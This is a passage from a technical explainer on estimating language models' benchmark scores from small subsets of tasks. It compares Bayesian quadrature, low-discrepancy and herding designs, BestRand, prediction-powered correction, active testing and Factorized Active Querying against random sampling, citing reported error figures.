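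The main results contain similar failures. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, quadrature on chosen tasks was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was less accurate than random sampling on four of seven datasets. Both models are weaker than most of the others and fail different tasks from them. But a strong model can also be a poor match for the others. For Claude 4.5 Opus, quadrature was less accurate than random sampling on four of nine datasets, though mostly by small margins.

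To avoid such failures, Huang and colleagues group models with similar results on other benchmarks and build the prior only from the new model's group. The main experiments used this method, so each new model had already been tested in full on the other datasets. If the group contains fewer than three past models, they recommend giving no estimate.

They compared several such rules in 78 experiments on six datasets, with 20 tasks each:

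| Past models used | Share with no estimate | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 2.77 | 1.31 |
| Similar group | 0% | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| Similar group, if it has at least three | 22% | 2.74 | 1.09 |
| All, if the new model's answers correlate at 0.7 or more with a past model's | 54% | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| Random choice | 0% | 4.08 | 3.16 |

Grouping alone increased the mean error because some groups were too small. Excluding small groups lowered the error to 2.74 points but left 17 cases without an estimate. Using every past model gave almost the same error and an estimate for every case. The comparison favours excluding small groups, because its average error leaves out those 17 cases.

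Without a minimum group size, a group can contain only one past model. This probably happened on DICES for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, because the error for each was the same whether the tasks were random or chosen and whether or not the predictions were rounded. A single model provides no covariances, so the estimate is that model's score, whatever the new model answers. Random sampling was more accurate for three of the four models.

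The minimum-size rule relies on results from other benchmarks, so an evaluator can apply it before running any tasks. If the minimum isn't met, the evaluator can use the whole budget for a random sample instead of quadrature. Checking first is better because the plain average of tasks chosen by quadrature isn't an unbiased estimate of the full-pool score.

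## Can spreading tasks evenly beat drawing them at random?

Low-discrepancy designs apply the lesson of the four-task example in the previous section to whole benchmarks. They avoid selecting similar tasks, so a plain average of the scores may be almost as accurate as Bayesian quadrature.

### Discrepancy in a cube

The idea comes from numerical integration, where the aim is to find the average of a function over a cube. Suppose each task has d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests n tasks. For any box with one corner at the origin, compare the share of test tasks inside the box with the box's volume. The discrepancy D is the largest gap between the two over all such boxes. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality uses it to limit the error:

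|test average − true average| ≤ V × D

V is the variation of the score function, the total amount it rises and falls. The evaluator can reduce D by choosing tasks well, but V depends on the model.

In one dimension, the error bound can be very small. If a model's score falls steadily from 100% on the easiest tasks to 0% on the hardest, the variation is 1. A hundred evenly spaced tasks have a discrepancy of 0.005, so the error is at most half a percentage point. A hundred random tasks typically have a discrepancy of about 0.09. But on most benchmarks, the score on each task is either 0 or 1, and every switch between success and failure along the scale adds 1 to the variation. With 40 switches, the bound for the evenly spaced tasks rises to 20 percentage points.

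More dimensions weaken the guarantee much further. Sobol sequences, a standard way to spread points over a cube, have a discrepancy of at most a constant times (log n)^d / n. The error of a random sample shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Leaving out the constants, the two rates compare as follows:

| Rate | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, any dimension | 0.10 | 0.01 |
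| Sobol, 1 dimension | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Sobol, 2 dimensions | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| Sobol, 3 dimensions | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Sobol, 10 dimensions | 43,000 | 440,000 |

A discrepancy can never exceed 1, so a limit of 43,000 guarantees nothing. In ten dimensions, the expression grows until n is about 22,000 and falls below 1/√n only at around 10³⁹ tasks. Sobol points often do far better in practice than the bound suggests, especially when the function depends mainly on a few coordinates. But the bound doesn't guarantee this, so an evaluator who expects it is relying on an assumption about the model's scores.

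A benchmark also has no natural equivalent of the cube that a Sobol sequence fills. The sequence is a list of coordinates, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). An engineer can run a simulation at exactly those settings, but a benchmark is a finite list of texts, and there may be no task near a given point. Embeddings give the texts coordinates, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the texts tend to form clumps with a lot of empty space between them. Replacing each Sobol point with the nearest task would favour isolated tasks, because each is the nearest task to a large empty region.

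A test should match the pool's mix of tasks rather than fill the space evenly. The full-pool score gives every task equal weight, so if 60% of the pool is algebra, about 60% of the test should be algebra too, even if the algebra tasks occupy a small region of the space.

### Discrepancy with a kernel

A kernel, which measures how similar two tasks are, gives a version of discrepancy that needs no cube. It compares the test directly with the pool:

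D² = (average kernel value within the pool) − 2 × (average between test and pool) + (average within the test)

Each average covers all pairs, including each task paired with itself. D is small when the test tasks resemble the pool but not each other. As before, the error of the plain average is at most D times the size of the score function. This size is large when scores differ sharply between similar tasks.

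In the four-task example, each task had variance v, and scores within a pair had a correlation of 0.8. For one task from each pair, D² is 0.45v − 0.9v + 0.5v = 0.05v. For two tasks from the same pair, D² is 0.45v − 0.9v + 0.9v = 0.45v.

Kernel herding reduces this discrepancy by adding one task at a time. If the test already has n tasks, the next is the one with the highest value of

(average kernel value with the pool) − (sum of kernel values with the chosen tasks) / (n + 1)

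After task 1, this gives 0.05v for task 2 and 0.45v for tasks 3 and 4, so herding moves to the other pair.

Support points come from a similar method that uses the distance between tasks, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a length scale. The method picks the test tasks that minimise twice the average distance between test tasks and pool tasks, minus the average distance among the test tasks.

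In *Model predictivity assessment*, Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022) tried herding and support points on the related problem of choosing 4 to 50 points at which to check a statistical model of a numerical function. Both methods generally needed fewer points to reach an accurate estimate than a method that repeatedly picks a point far from those already chosen. Fekhari and colleagues thought this was because the two methods also match the distribution of the inputs. They also found that the length scale strongly influenced which points herding picked.

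### Why weighted herding is Bayesian quadrature

Herding gives every test task the same weight. *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* (Huszár and Duvenaud, 2012) lets the weights vary. If the scores come from a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero, the expected squared error of any weighted average equals the squared discrepancy between the pool and the weighted test. Bayesian quadrature uses the weights that minimise this discrepancy, and the variance it gives is the minimum squared discrepancy. For the same tasks and kernel, quadrature's calculated error is therefore never larger than herding's.

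With one task from each pair in the example, the best weights are 0.45 each instead of 0.5, which lowers the squared error from 0.05v to 0.045v. The remaining weight of 0.1 goes to the prior mean, so if the prior mean was 50%, a model that solves both tasks gets an estimate of 95%. The gain can be larger, as in one of Huszár and Duvenaud's illustrations, where eight weighted quadrature points had the same discrepancy as 20 herding points. Some of the best weights can be negative.

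The equivalence holds only if the kernel is right. An evaluator who doubts the kernel may prefer equal weights, because herding uses the kernel only to choose the tasks. Neither method draws tasks at random, so the evaluator can't calculate an ordinary standard error from the scores.

### A ceiling on the gain

Every method of this kind relies on some features of the tasks, such as their text, to decide which ones are similar. Let R² be the share of the variance in the new model's scores that those features explain. A perfectly balanced test removes that share of the error variance and leaves the rest. The work of n balanced tasks is then equal to that of n / (1 − R²) random ones. For a model that scores 70%, tested on 100 tasks, the limits are:

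| Variance explained | Equivalent random tasks | Lowest standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 10% | 111 | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 125 | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 80% | 500 | 2.0 points |

Stratified sampling has the same limit. In the earlier example, where a model solves 90% of the tasks in one half of a pool and 50% in the other, the split explains 19% of the variance.

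A chosen set can also do worse than a random one. The formula assumes that the unexplained part of the scores behaves as it would in a random draw, but an algorithm that selects tasks with unusual text may also select unusually hard or badly written ones.

### Choosing tasks by their text

In the MINCE experiments, clustering questions by their text did no better than drawing them at random. Clustering is the simplest way to use text, which is the obvious feature to use on a new benchmark. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoT-Core* that a question's wording is a poor guide to the reasoning it demands. For example, two physics questions about different experiments may require the same time dilation calculation.

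Their method has a small language model write out a step-by-step solution to every question, whether or not the answer is right. It turns each question and its solution into a single embedding, sorts these into as many clusters as there will be test questions, and picks the question nearest the centre of each cluster. Pan and colleagues compared it with other methods on 100 AI models. These are the estimation errors in percentage points with 10% of each benchmark:

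| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.46 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 7.97 |
| Farthest-point selection | 2.83 | 3.93 | 3.34 | 8.21 |
| Clusters of questions | 2.41 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 8.59 |
| Clusters of questions and solutions | 2.09 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 7.31 |

The solutions helped on all four benchmarks at this size. The method beat random sampling in 15 of the 19 combinations of benchmark and test size, but the median reduction in error across all 19 was only about 5%. Drawing roughly 10% more tasks at random would reduce error by the same amount. The method also needs a model to write a solution to every task in the pool, although a model with about a billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 72 billion.

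Farthest-point selection, which keeps adding the question least like those already chosen, was worse than random sampling on all four benchmarks, even though it comes closest to filling the space evenly. With clustering by question text, error on MMLU rose from 1.54 points with 10% of the questions to 2.52 with 20%. Chance error shrinks as a test grows, so most of this must be bias. One possible cause is that a plain average over clusters gives small clusters as much weight as large ones.

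The most favourable result for text comes from Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. They pooled 61,498 tasks from 35 benchmarks and ran 18 models on them. Their method, facility location, takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. For each task in the pool, it finds the most similar test task, and it chooses the test that makes the total of these similarities as large as possible. The similarities come from embeddings of the tasks and, where available, their answers. The target was each model's average over the 35 benchmarks, with every benchmark counting equally. The errors below are percentages of the model's score, not percentage points:

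| Method | 80 tasks | 120 tasks | 160 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Farthest-point selection | 13.9% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Facility location clearly beat this version of random sampling, but that version was probably too weak a baseline. Its error hardly fell when the test grew from 80 to 200 tasks, although it should have fallen by more than a third. MMLU and MMLU-Pro make up 42% of the pool, while three of the mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each. A random draw from the whole pool would usually miss those three, and the estimate leaves out any benchmark with no test tasks. Facility location avoided this because Yao and colleagues set the similarity between tasks from different benchmarks to zero, which spread the test tasks across benchmarks. A version without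 this rule also beat random sampling, but it may still have covered more benchmarks than a random draw, because it chose tasks with different kinds of text.

An evaluator could get the same protection by drawing an equal number of tasks at random from each benchmark. With 200 tasks and models that score 60% on average, the standard error formula gives a relative error of at most about 4.6%, which is lower than the 5.3% for facility location. Yao and colleagues also used past models' scores to tune one of facility location's settings, so the method wasn't entirely independent of past results.

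Facility location did much worse within single benchmarks. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested it and three other text-only methods with 20% of the tasks. These methods often had substantially larger errors than random sampling, and their accuracy varied widely between benchmarks.

One of those methods comes from Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*. It links pairs of tasks in a graph and selects the largest set in which no two tasks are linked. The stated aim is to avoid similar tasks, so similar tasks should be linked. But the paper's formal definition links tasks that are far apart, which would select a set of similar tasks. On four benchmarks and 66 models, rankings from tests averaging 429 tasks had a rank correlation of 0.992 with the full ranking, and those from tests averaging 70 tasks had a correlation of 0.905.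 The main results don't include score errors or a comparison with a random sample. The models' scores on one benchmark ranged from 17% to 90%, so a random test would also have put most of them in roughly the right order.

Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that a changed ranking can be an improvement, because a benchmark may contain too many tasks of one kind. That may be a good reason to redesign a benchmark, but it doesn't help an evaluator estimate the existing full-pool score.

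These benchmark studies use clustering, graphs or similarity scores to choose from existing tasks. None describes using a Sobol sequence or any other formal low-discrepancy sequence. Their results are therefore evidence about even coverage in general, and the classical bounds don't apply to them.

### Why one draw shifts every model

Ling and colleagues also propose a method called BestRand, which uses a few past models' scores instead of text. It starts from the fact that a random test that is too easy raises nearly every model's score at once. The average error over M models, which they call the common shift, has a standard deviation of

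s = σ √((N − n) / (n(N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here σ is the standard deviation of one model's scores across tasks, N is the size of the pool, n is the number of test tasks and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. The formula assumes that σ and ρ are the same for all models. The first part is the ordinary standard error with the finite-pool correction. As M grows, the second part approaches √ρ rather than zero, so testing more models on the same tasks can't average the shift away.

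A test of 100 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 might be given to many models that score about 70%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Each model's score then has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the shift shared by all models has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the shift is zero, the scores are still off by about 2.5 points on average. In about one draw in 20, the shift exceeds 6 points in either direction, and the average error is at least that large. Most random tests are therefore fairly good and a few are bad for every model, which is why Ling and colleagues call random sampling "almost enough".

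### How BestRand picks a test

BestRand tries to avoid the bad draws. The past models that it uses to compare tests are called probe models. To choose a test of n tasks, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw 4n tasks at random, or take the whole pool if it is smaller, and run five probe models on them.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on these tasks.
3. Draw 128 random tests of n tasks from among them. For each test, add up the squared gaps between the probe models' scores on the test and their averages from step 2.
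4. Keep the test with the smallest total, run every new model on it, and report the plain average.

Step 3 needs no further model runs because the probe models' answers are already available. Researchers use a similar method, called rerandomisation, to balance treatment groups in medical and social experiments.

If the probe models explain a share R² of the variation in task difficulty, perfect matching would reduce the shift's standard deviation from s to s√(1 − R²). It would not reduce the errors specific to each new model. If a new model has nothing in common with the probe models, matching shouldn't help, but the test should still behave much like a random sample. Farthest-point selection lacks this safeguard because it is designed to pick unusual tasks.

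Ling and colleagues compared BestRand with other methods on 44 text, 16 multimodal and 10 agent benchmarks. (Multimodal benchmarks combine text with images.) Every method that uses past results had five past models, and the researchers measured the errors on between 5 and 20 other models per benchmark. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Text, 2% of tasks | Text, 10% | Text, 50% | Multimodal, 10% | Agent, 10% |
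|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 6.66 | 7.84 |

ZipBench adds artificial past models to the response table before fitting an item-response model. Anchor Points clusters tasks by past models' answers and does not use an item-response model.

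With 10% of the text tasks, BestRand's error was 16% lower than random sampling's. Random sampling would need about 13.5% of the tasks to be as accurate. In the example above, removing the common shift completely would have lowered the average error by 29%, so a 16% reduction is plausible for an imperfect match. BestRand was also about half as likely as random sampling, tinyBenchmarks or ZipBench to produce an error larger than random sampling's typical error.

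Five past models are far too few for tinyBenchmarks, which had to estimate ten abilities per model from their answers in this comparison. Its developers tested it with nearly 300. When Ling and colleagues gave the methods results from hundreds of past models, the fitted methods improved, and BestRand was about as accurate as the best of them. BestRand's advantage is therefore greatest when there are few past results.

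BestRand also beat random sampling when weaker past models served as probes for stronger new ones. With 20% of the tasks, its error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random sampling and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks. The choice of probe models made little difference, except that using only low-scoring ones gave worse results than using models from across the range of scores.

Rankings hardly improved. With 10% of the text tasks, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.904 for BestRand and 0.903 for random sampling. The theory predicts this, since a shift that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

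The same procedure can balance several measures at once. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark with 220 routes, Ling and colleagues used half the routes to estimate four measures, including success rate and smoothness. Random sampling had an average error of 1.99. Matching the probe models' success rates lowered this to 1.89, and matching all four measures lowered it to 1.47.

If the probe models' results aren't already available, collecting them can take more runs than the method saves. For a test with 10% of the tasks, five probe models must each attempt 40% of the pool, which takes as many runs as two full evaluations. BestRand then saves about 3.5% of a full evaluation per new model, compared with an equally accurate random sample, so the evaluator would have to test nearly 60 new models to make up for the probe runs.

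## Can predictions be corrected so that a wrong model does not bias the score?

Item-response models and Bayesian quadrature fill in missing scores with predictions, so errors in the predictions carry over into the estimate. A plain average of scores on random tasks avoids this, but doesn't use past results, which could help predict scores on the untested tasks. Prediction correction combines the two approaches.

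### Predict, average, correct

The evaluator takes three steps:

1. Predict the new model's score on every task in the pool. The predictions can come from past averages, an item-response model or even guesswork.
2. Average the predictions over the whole pool.
3. Run the model on n randomly drawn tasks, subtract each prediction from the actual score, and add the average difference to the result of step 2.

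If p(x) is the prediction for task x and y(x) is the actual score, then

estimate = (1/N) Σ p(x) + (1/n) Σ (y(x) − p(x))

where the first sum covers all N tasks in the pool and the second covers the n tested tasks.

Suppose a new model would solve 70% of a pool of 1,000 tasks, but a bad predictor, built from much weaker models, puts its average at 45%. The evaluator runs 50 random tasks. The table shows two possible draws, one too hard and one too easy:

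| Draw | Observed score | Average prediction on the 50 tasks | Average error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 64% | 41% | +23 points | 45 + 23 = 68% |
| Easy | 76% | 49% | +27 points | 45 + 27 = 72% |

The predictor is off by 25 points, but the corrected estimates are off by only 2. The plain averages are off by 6 because they give no way to tell whether a draw of tasks was unusually hard or easy. The predictions help detect this even though they are all too low.

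The estimate is unbiased because, over all possible random draws, the average prediction on the tested tasks equals the average prediction on the pool, so the two cancel and leave the average score. This works for any predictions the evaluator fixes before seeing the new model's answers.

A bad predictor can still make the estimate much less precise. The small pool in the first section had six tasks, of which model D would solve the first three. This is how three predictors do over all 15 possible pairs of test tasks:

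| Predictor | Predictions for tasks 1 to 6 (%) | Average prediction | Average corrected estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past models' averages | 100, 67, 100, 33, 33, 0 | 56% | 50% | 13 points |
| The same guess for every task | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 50% | 20 points |
| Mostly backwards | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 0 | 33% | 50% | 47 points |

All three predictors give estimates that are right on average. The constant guess gives exactly the same estimates as random sampling, and the backwards predictor more than doubles the error.

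### How much the variance falls

The variance of the corrected estimate depends on how much the differences y(x) − p(x) vary, just as the variance of a plain average depends on how much the scores vary. The evaluator can calculate an ordinary standard error from those differences.

To guard against poor predictions, the evaluator can shrink their influence with a multiplier λ:

estimate = average observed score + λ × (average prediction on the pool − average prediction on the tested tasks)

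Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 gives random sampling. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. The best λ is the correlation ρ between predictions and scores, times the ratio of the scores' standard deviation to the predictions' standard deviation. At that value, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of random sampling.

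With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 36%, so 50 tasks give the same precision as about 78 (50 / 0.64) would without the predictions. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error falls from 6.5 to 5.2 percentage points. With no correlation, the best multiplier is zero, so the predictions don't reduce the standard error.

The evaluator rarely knows the best multiplier in advance. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, suggest fixing it at 1 for a strong predictor or at ½ to be cautious. If the predictions vary as much as the scores, 50 tested tasks are worth the following number of random ones:

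| Correlation | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 53 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 77 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 143 | 263 |

A predictor can rank tasks correctly and still make the estimate less precise if its predictions are too extreme. Suppose it predicts 90% for half the tasks and 10% for the rest, but the model solves 70% of the first half and 50% of the second. The variance per task is 0.24 for random sampling but 0.32 after correction with λ = 1. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), van der Laan and van der Laan recommend first using the tested tasks to calibrate the predictions, which means adjusting them to match the observed success rates. In this example, perfect calibration would lower the variance to 0.23, which is only slightly better than random sampling because the two halves differ little in difficulty.

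### Fitting the predictor on the tested tasks

The proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies if the evaluator also uses the tested tasks to choose the multiplier or fit the predictor. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Mani, Xu and colleagues analyzed the case where only the multiplier is chosen this way. If the pool is very large and predictions and scores follow bell curves, the method beats random sampling only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tested tasks. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 tasks and 0.24 for 20. Below it, estimating the multiplier adds more error than the predictions remove.

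For other kinds of scores, the estimate also has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labelled examples, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals computed without the predictions.

Cross-fitting removes the bias. The evaluator splits the tested tasks in half, uses each half to choose a multiplier for the other, and averages the two estimates. Because each multiplier is based on only half the tasks, the correlation has to exceed 0.21 with 50 tasks, or 0.35 with 20.

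Fitting the whole predictor on the tested tasks causes a bigger problem, because a flexible predictor can match those tasks closely and still be wrong about the rest. The correction is then too small. An ordinary linear regression with an intercept has an average error of exactly zero on the tasks used to fit it, so step 3 adds nothing.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests each new model on 50 random tasks and uses the results to fit a regression that predicts the model's score on a task from past models' scores. The regression penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true score as the number of test tasks grows, but it isn't exactly unbiased with 50 tasks. It was still more accurate than random sampling across 19 benchmarks, usually by a modest margin.

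### One idea under several names

Statisticians developed the same correction in several fields. According to Mani and colleagues, survey researchers call the version with λ = 1 the difference estimator, and a version with a fitted multiplier is equivalent to their generalised regression estimator. Researchers studying missing data developed augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) in the 1990s. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), with confidence intervals that require no assumptions about the predictor. They used it in fields such as astronomy and ecology, where measurements are scarce but predictions are easy to produce.

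As van der Laan and van der Laan explain, the original form of prediction-powered inference averages predictions over only the untested cases, while AIPW averages them over all cases. This difference matters when a test covers much of a small pool. If an evaluator runs 50 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and has a perfect predictor, AIPW gives the exact full-pool score, while the original form gives the average score on the 39 untested tasks. A later version, PPI++, is AIPW with a multiplier fitted to the data.

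### Drawing some tasks more often than others

AIPW also works when the evaluator deliberately draws some tasks more often than others. The basic technique, inverse-probability weighting, gives each result a weight of 1 / (Nq), where q is the probability of choosing that task on a given draw. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on surveys.

Suppose a pool has 20 hard tasks and 80 easy ones, and a model solves 20% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones, for a full-pool score of 76%. If the evaluator takes half the draws from the hard tasks, the plain average will be about 55%. Weighting each hard-task result by 0.4 and each easy-task result by 1.6 brings the expected estimate back to 76%.

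With predictions, the weights apply only to the prediction errors:

estimate = (1/N) Σ p(x) + (1/n) Σ (y(x) − p(x)) / (Nq(x))

The best approach is to draw each task with probability proportional to the size of its prediction error, which the evaluator has to guess beforehand. If the predictor gives a well-calibrated chance of success p, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)). A task with a 50% chance of success should then be drawn 2.3 times as often as one with a 5% chance.

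Inverse-probability weighting alone gives unbiased estimates, but a few very large weights can make every individual estimate useless. Suppose 100 tasks in a pool of 1,000 each have a hundredth of the average chance of selection, and the new model solves all of them. About 19 in 20 tests of 50 tasks include none of the 100, and their estimates are about 10 percentage points too low on average. About 1 in 20 includes one of them, and its weight of 100 adds 100/50, or 200 percentage points, to the estimate.

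Large weights are less dangerous when the predictions are good, because they then multiply small errors. Evaluators can also limit the weights by choosing a fixed share of the tasks with equal probability. If that share is 5%, no weight can exceed 20.

### Active testing

Active testing combines unequal sampling with a surrogate model, a second model whose predictions indicate which tasks are likely to be informative. It usually relies on the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). Ordinary inverse-probability weights allow the evaluator to draw the same task twice, but LURE is designed for tests without repeats. The weight of the m-th task drawn is

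v = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

At that point, N − m + 1 tasks remain, so (N − m + 1)q is the task's chance of selection divided by its chance in an equal draw. All weights are 1 if every draw gives the remaining tasks equal chances, or if the test covers the whole pool. In a test of 100 tasks from a pool of 1,000, the first task has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely as average to be drawn, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

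*Active Testing* (2021) applied LURE to model evaluation and showed that, without LURE's weights, the chosen tasks make a model look worse than it is. But the weights can't be revised later, and Kossen and colleagues warn that poorly chosen selection probabilities at the start of a test can greatly increase the variance of the final estimate.

Early versions retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes a lot of compute for language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate after that. They used versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, both as surrogates and as the models being tested. The main comparison covered four text-classification datasets, including film reviews and financial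 news, and used between 1 and 400 labels. The method was more likely to choose examples on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed.

Across these settings, the median error was 32% lower than with random sampling, with reductions typically between 25% and 50%. These appear to be squared errors, so a 32% reduction is equivalent to collecting about 47% more random labels, or to reducing the typical absolute error by about 18%. The measure was log loss rather than accuracy, and log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The gain could be smaller for right-or-wrong scores, because a few tasks can't dominate the average in the same way.

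The smaller Llama model worked well as a surrogate for the larger one. On the harder MMLU questions, active testing still beat random sampling in most cases. Using the surrogate's predictions as the estimate, without correction, worked well in one case but was otherwise much worse than LURE.

Most of these experiments assume that obtaining labels takes a lot of resources and running the model takes few. On most benchmarks, the answers are already known and running the model takes most of the resources. Berrada and colleagues also tested that situation, by choosing tasks on which the surrogate did badly. This beat random sampling on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

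Active testing failed when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the evaluation of the same model on film reviews. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% had wrong labels, and removing these and other high-loss reviews solved the problem. The method probably failed because both models were confident of the true answers for the mislabelled reviews, which gave those reviews a small chance of selection and a large weight. When one was selected, its wrong label produced a huge loss, which the weight multiplied. The smaller surrogate, which was probably less confident, did not cause this problem.

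*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the method to tasks with free-form answers. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add prediction correction to LURE and choose examples by expected prediction error instead of expected loss. This improved estimates for image classifiers and for models that predict numbers from tables, but they didn't test it on language-model benchmarks.

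### Factorized Active Querying

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, apply AIPW to benchmarks with many past models. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, describes each language model by a list of numbers u and each question by a list v of the same length, between 8 and 64. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·v))

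where u·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers. This is essentially an item-response model with several abilities. The evaluator fits it to past results, even if some are missing, and gives the new model the average u of the past models. The test then repeats four steps:

1. Predict the new model's chance of success on every question.
2. Give each question a selection probability. Early in the test, this can favour questions that would teach the evaluator most about the model's average score. Later it favours those with the most uncertain results, in proportion to √(P(1 − P)). A share of the probability, 5% by default, is always spread equally over all questions.
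3. Draw a question, run the model on it, and calculate the average prediction plus the weighted error, as in the AIPW formula with n = 1.
4. Update u.

The final estimate is the average of the results from step 3. It is unbiased even though the predictor learns during the test, because the predictions and probabilities for each draw depend only on earlier answers.

Wu and colleagues used results from about 4,400 models on two sets of questions, one from MMLU-Pro and the other from five benchmarks combined. They treated the older half of the models as past models and the newer half as new ones. The tests used between 2.5% and 25% of the questions, and they repeated each test 100 times per model.

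With complete past results, random sampling needed four to five times as many questions to produce an equally narrow interval. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones would. This probably exaggerates the advantage. In the paper's version of random sampling, the number of questions varies by chance, but the formula divides the successes by the planned number rather than the actual one. That gives a variance of about p/n, where p is the model's true score, instead of the usual p(1 − p)/n. For a model that scores 40%, an ordinary random sample would need only 60% as many questions as the paper's version, which would reduce a fivefold gain to threefold.

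The other comparison is more convincing. The strongest alternative, which Wu and colleagues picked after seeing the results, still needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as the new method. The alternatives included versions of AIPW that used past models' average score on each question as the prediction.

The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, falling short by less than 1 percentage point in the smallest tests. Coverage was similar for older and newer models and for strong and weak ones. But the smallest tests had about 240 questions, so these results are not evidence that the intervals would work with 50. The 95% guarantee is also only approximate for a finite test. Wu and colleagues calculated a stricter margin that holds at any test size, but for 1,200 questions it was ±157 percentage points.

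The method may draw the same question more than once. Excluding questions already used, without changing the formulas, made the intervals miss the true score too often in larger tests. Repeated draws and large weights also reduce the method's advantage as the test grows. Another version used the same predictions but went through the questions in a fixed order, deciding at random whether to run each one. Its intervals were wider than the original method's in tests of less than about 10% of the questions, but eventually narrower in larger tests.

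The evaluator also has to choose the number of questions in advance. Hsu and Shekhar's intervals don't require this, but they narrow more slowly. They are built by betting against possible scores, and the bets have to stay small because a weight could be large.

The method needs less history than these experiments provided. It still clearly beat the alternatives with 12% of the past results, but with 0.1% its advantage was small, and it disappeared in the two largest tests. Wu and colleagues also tried the method on GPQA without fitting the predictor to any past GPQA results. They gave each question the average v of the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. At best, this worked as well as using 1.32 times as many random questions, and they still used 443 other models to tune the selection rule. With no history and no related benchmark, they expect no improvement over random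 sampling.

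## Which methods still beat random sampling, and for which models?

Which methods beat random sampling depends mainly on whether any past model is as strong as the new one. Zhang and colleagues, whose corrected estimate appeared in the previous section, showed this by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using complete results from between 83 and 448 models for each benchmark. Eighteen test language skills and knowledge, from judging film reviews to hard mathematics. The other is ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs to classify.

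### Similar models and stronger models

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose three-quarters of the models as past models and used the rest as new ones, so the two groups were about equally strong. In the second, the past models were the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30%. This is a form of extrapolation, which means estimating the score of a model that is stronger than, or unlike, the past models. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

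One of the simplest methods uses a random test of, for example, 50 tasks. The evaluator fits a regression to past models' data to predict a model's full-pool score from its results on those tasks, then applies it to the new model's results. The corrected estimate also uses a regression, but to predict the new model's result on each task.

The other methods choose tasks or fill in results in different ways:

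- The search method tries 10,000 random tests and keeps the one whose regression does best on past models left out of the fit.
- Joint optimisation adjusts the choice of tasks and the regression weights together.
- Lasso is a regression with a penalty that sets most tasks' weights to zero. The remaining tasks become the test.
- Matrix completion assumes that a few underlying patterns explain the whole response table, and uses them to fill in the new model's blanks.
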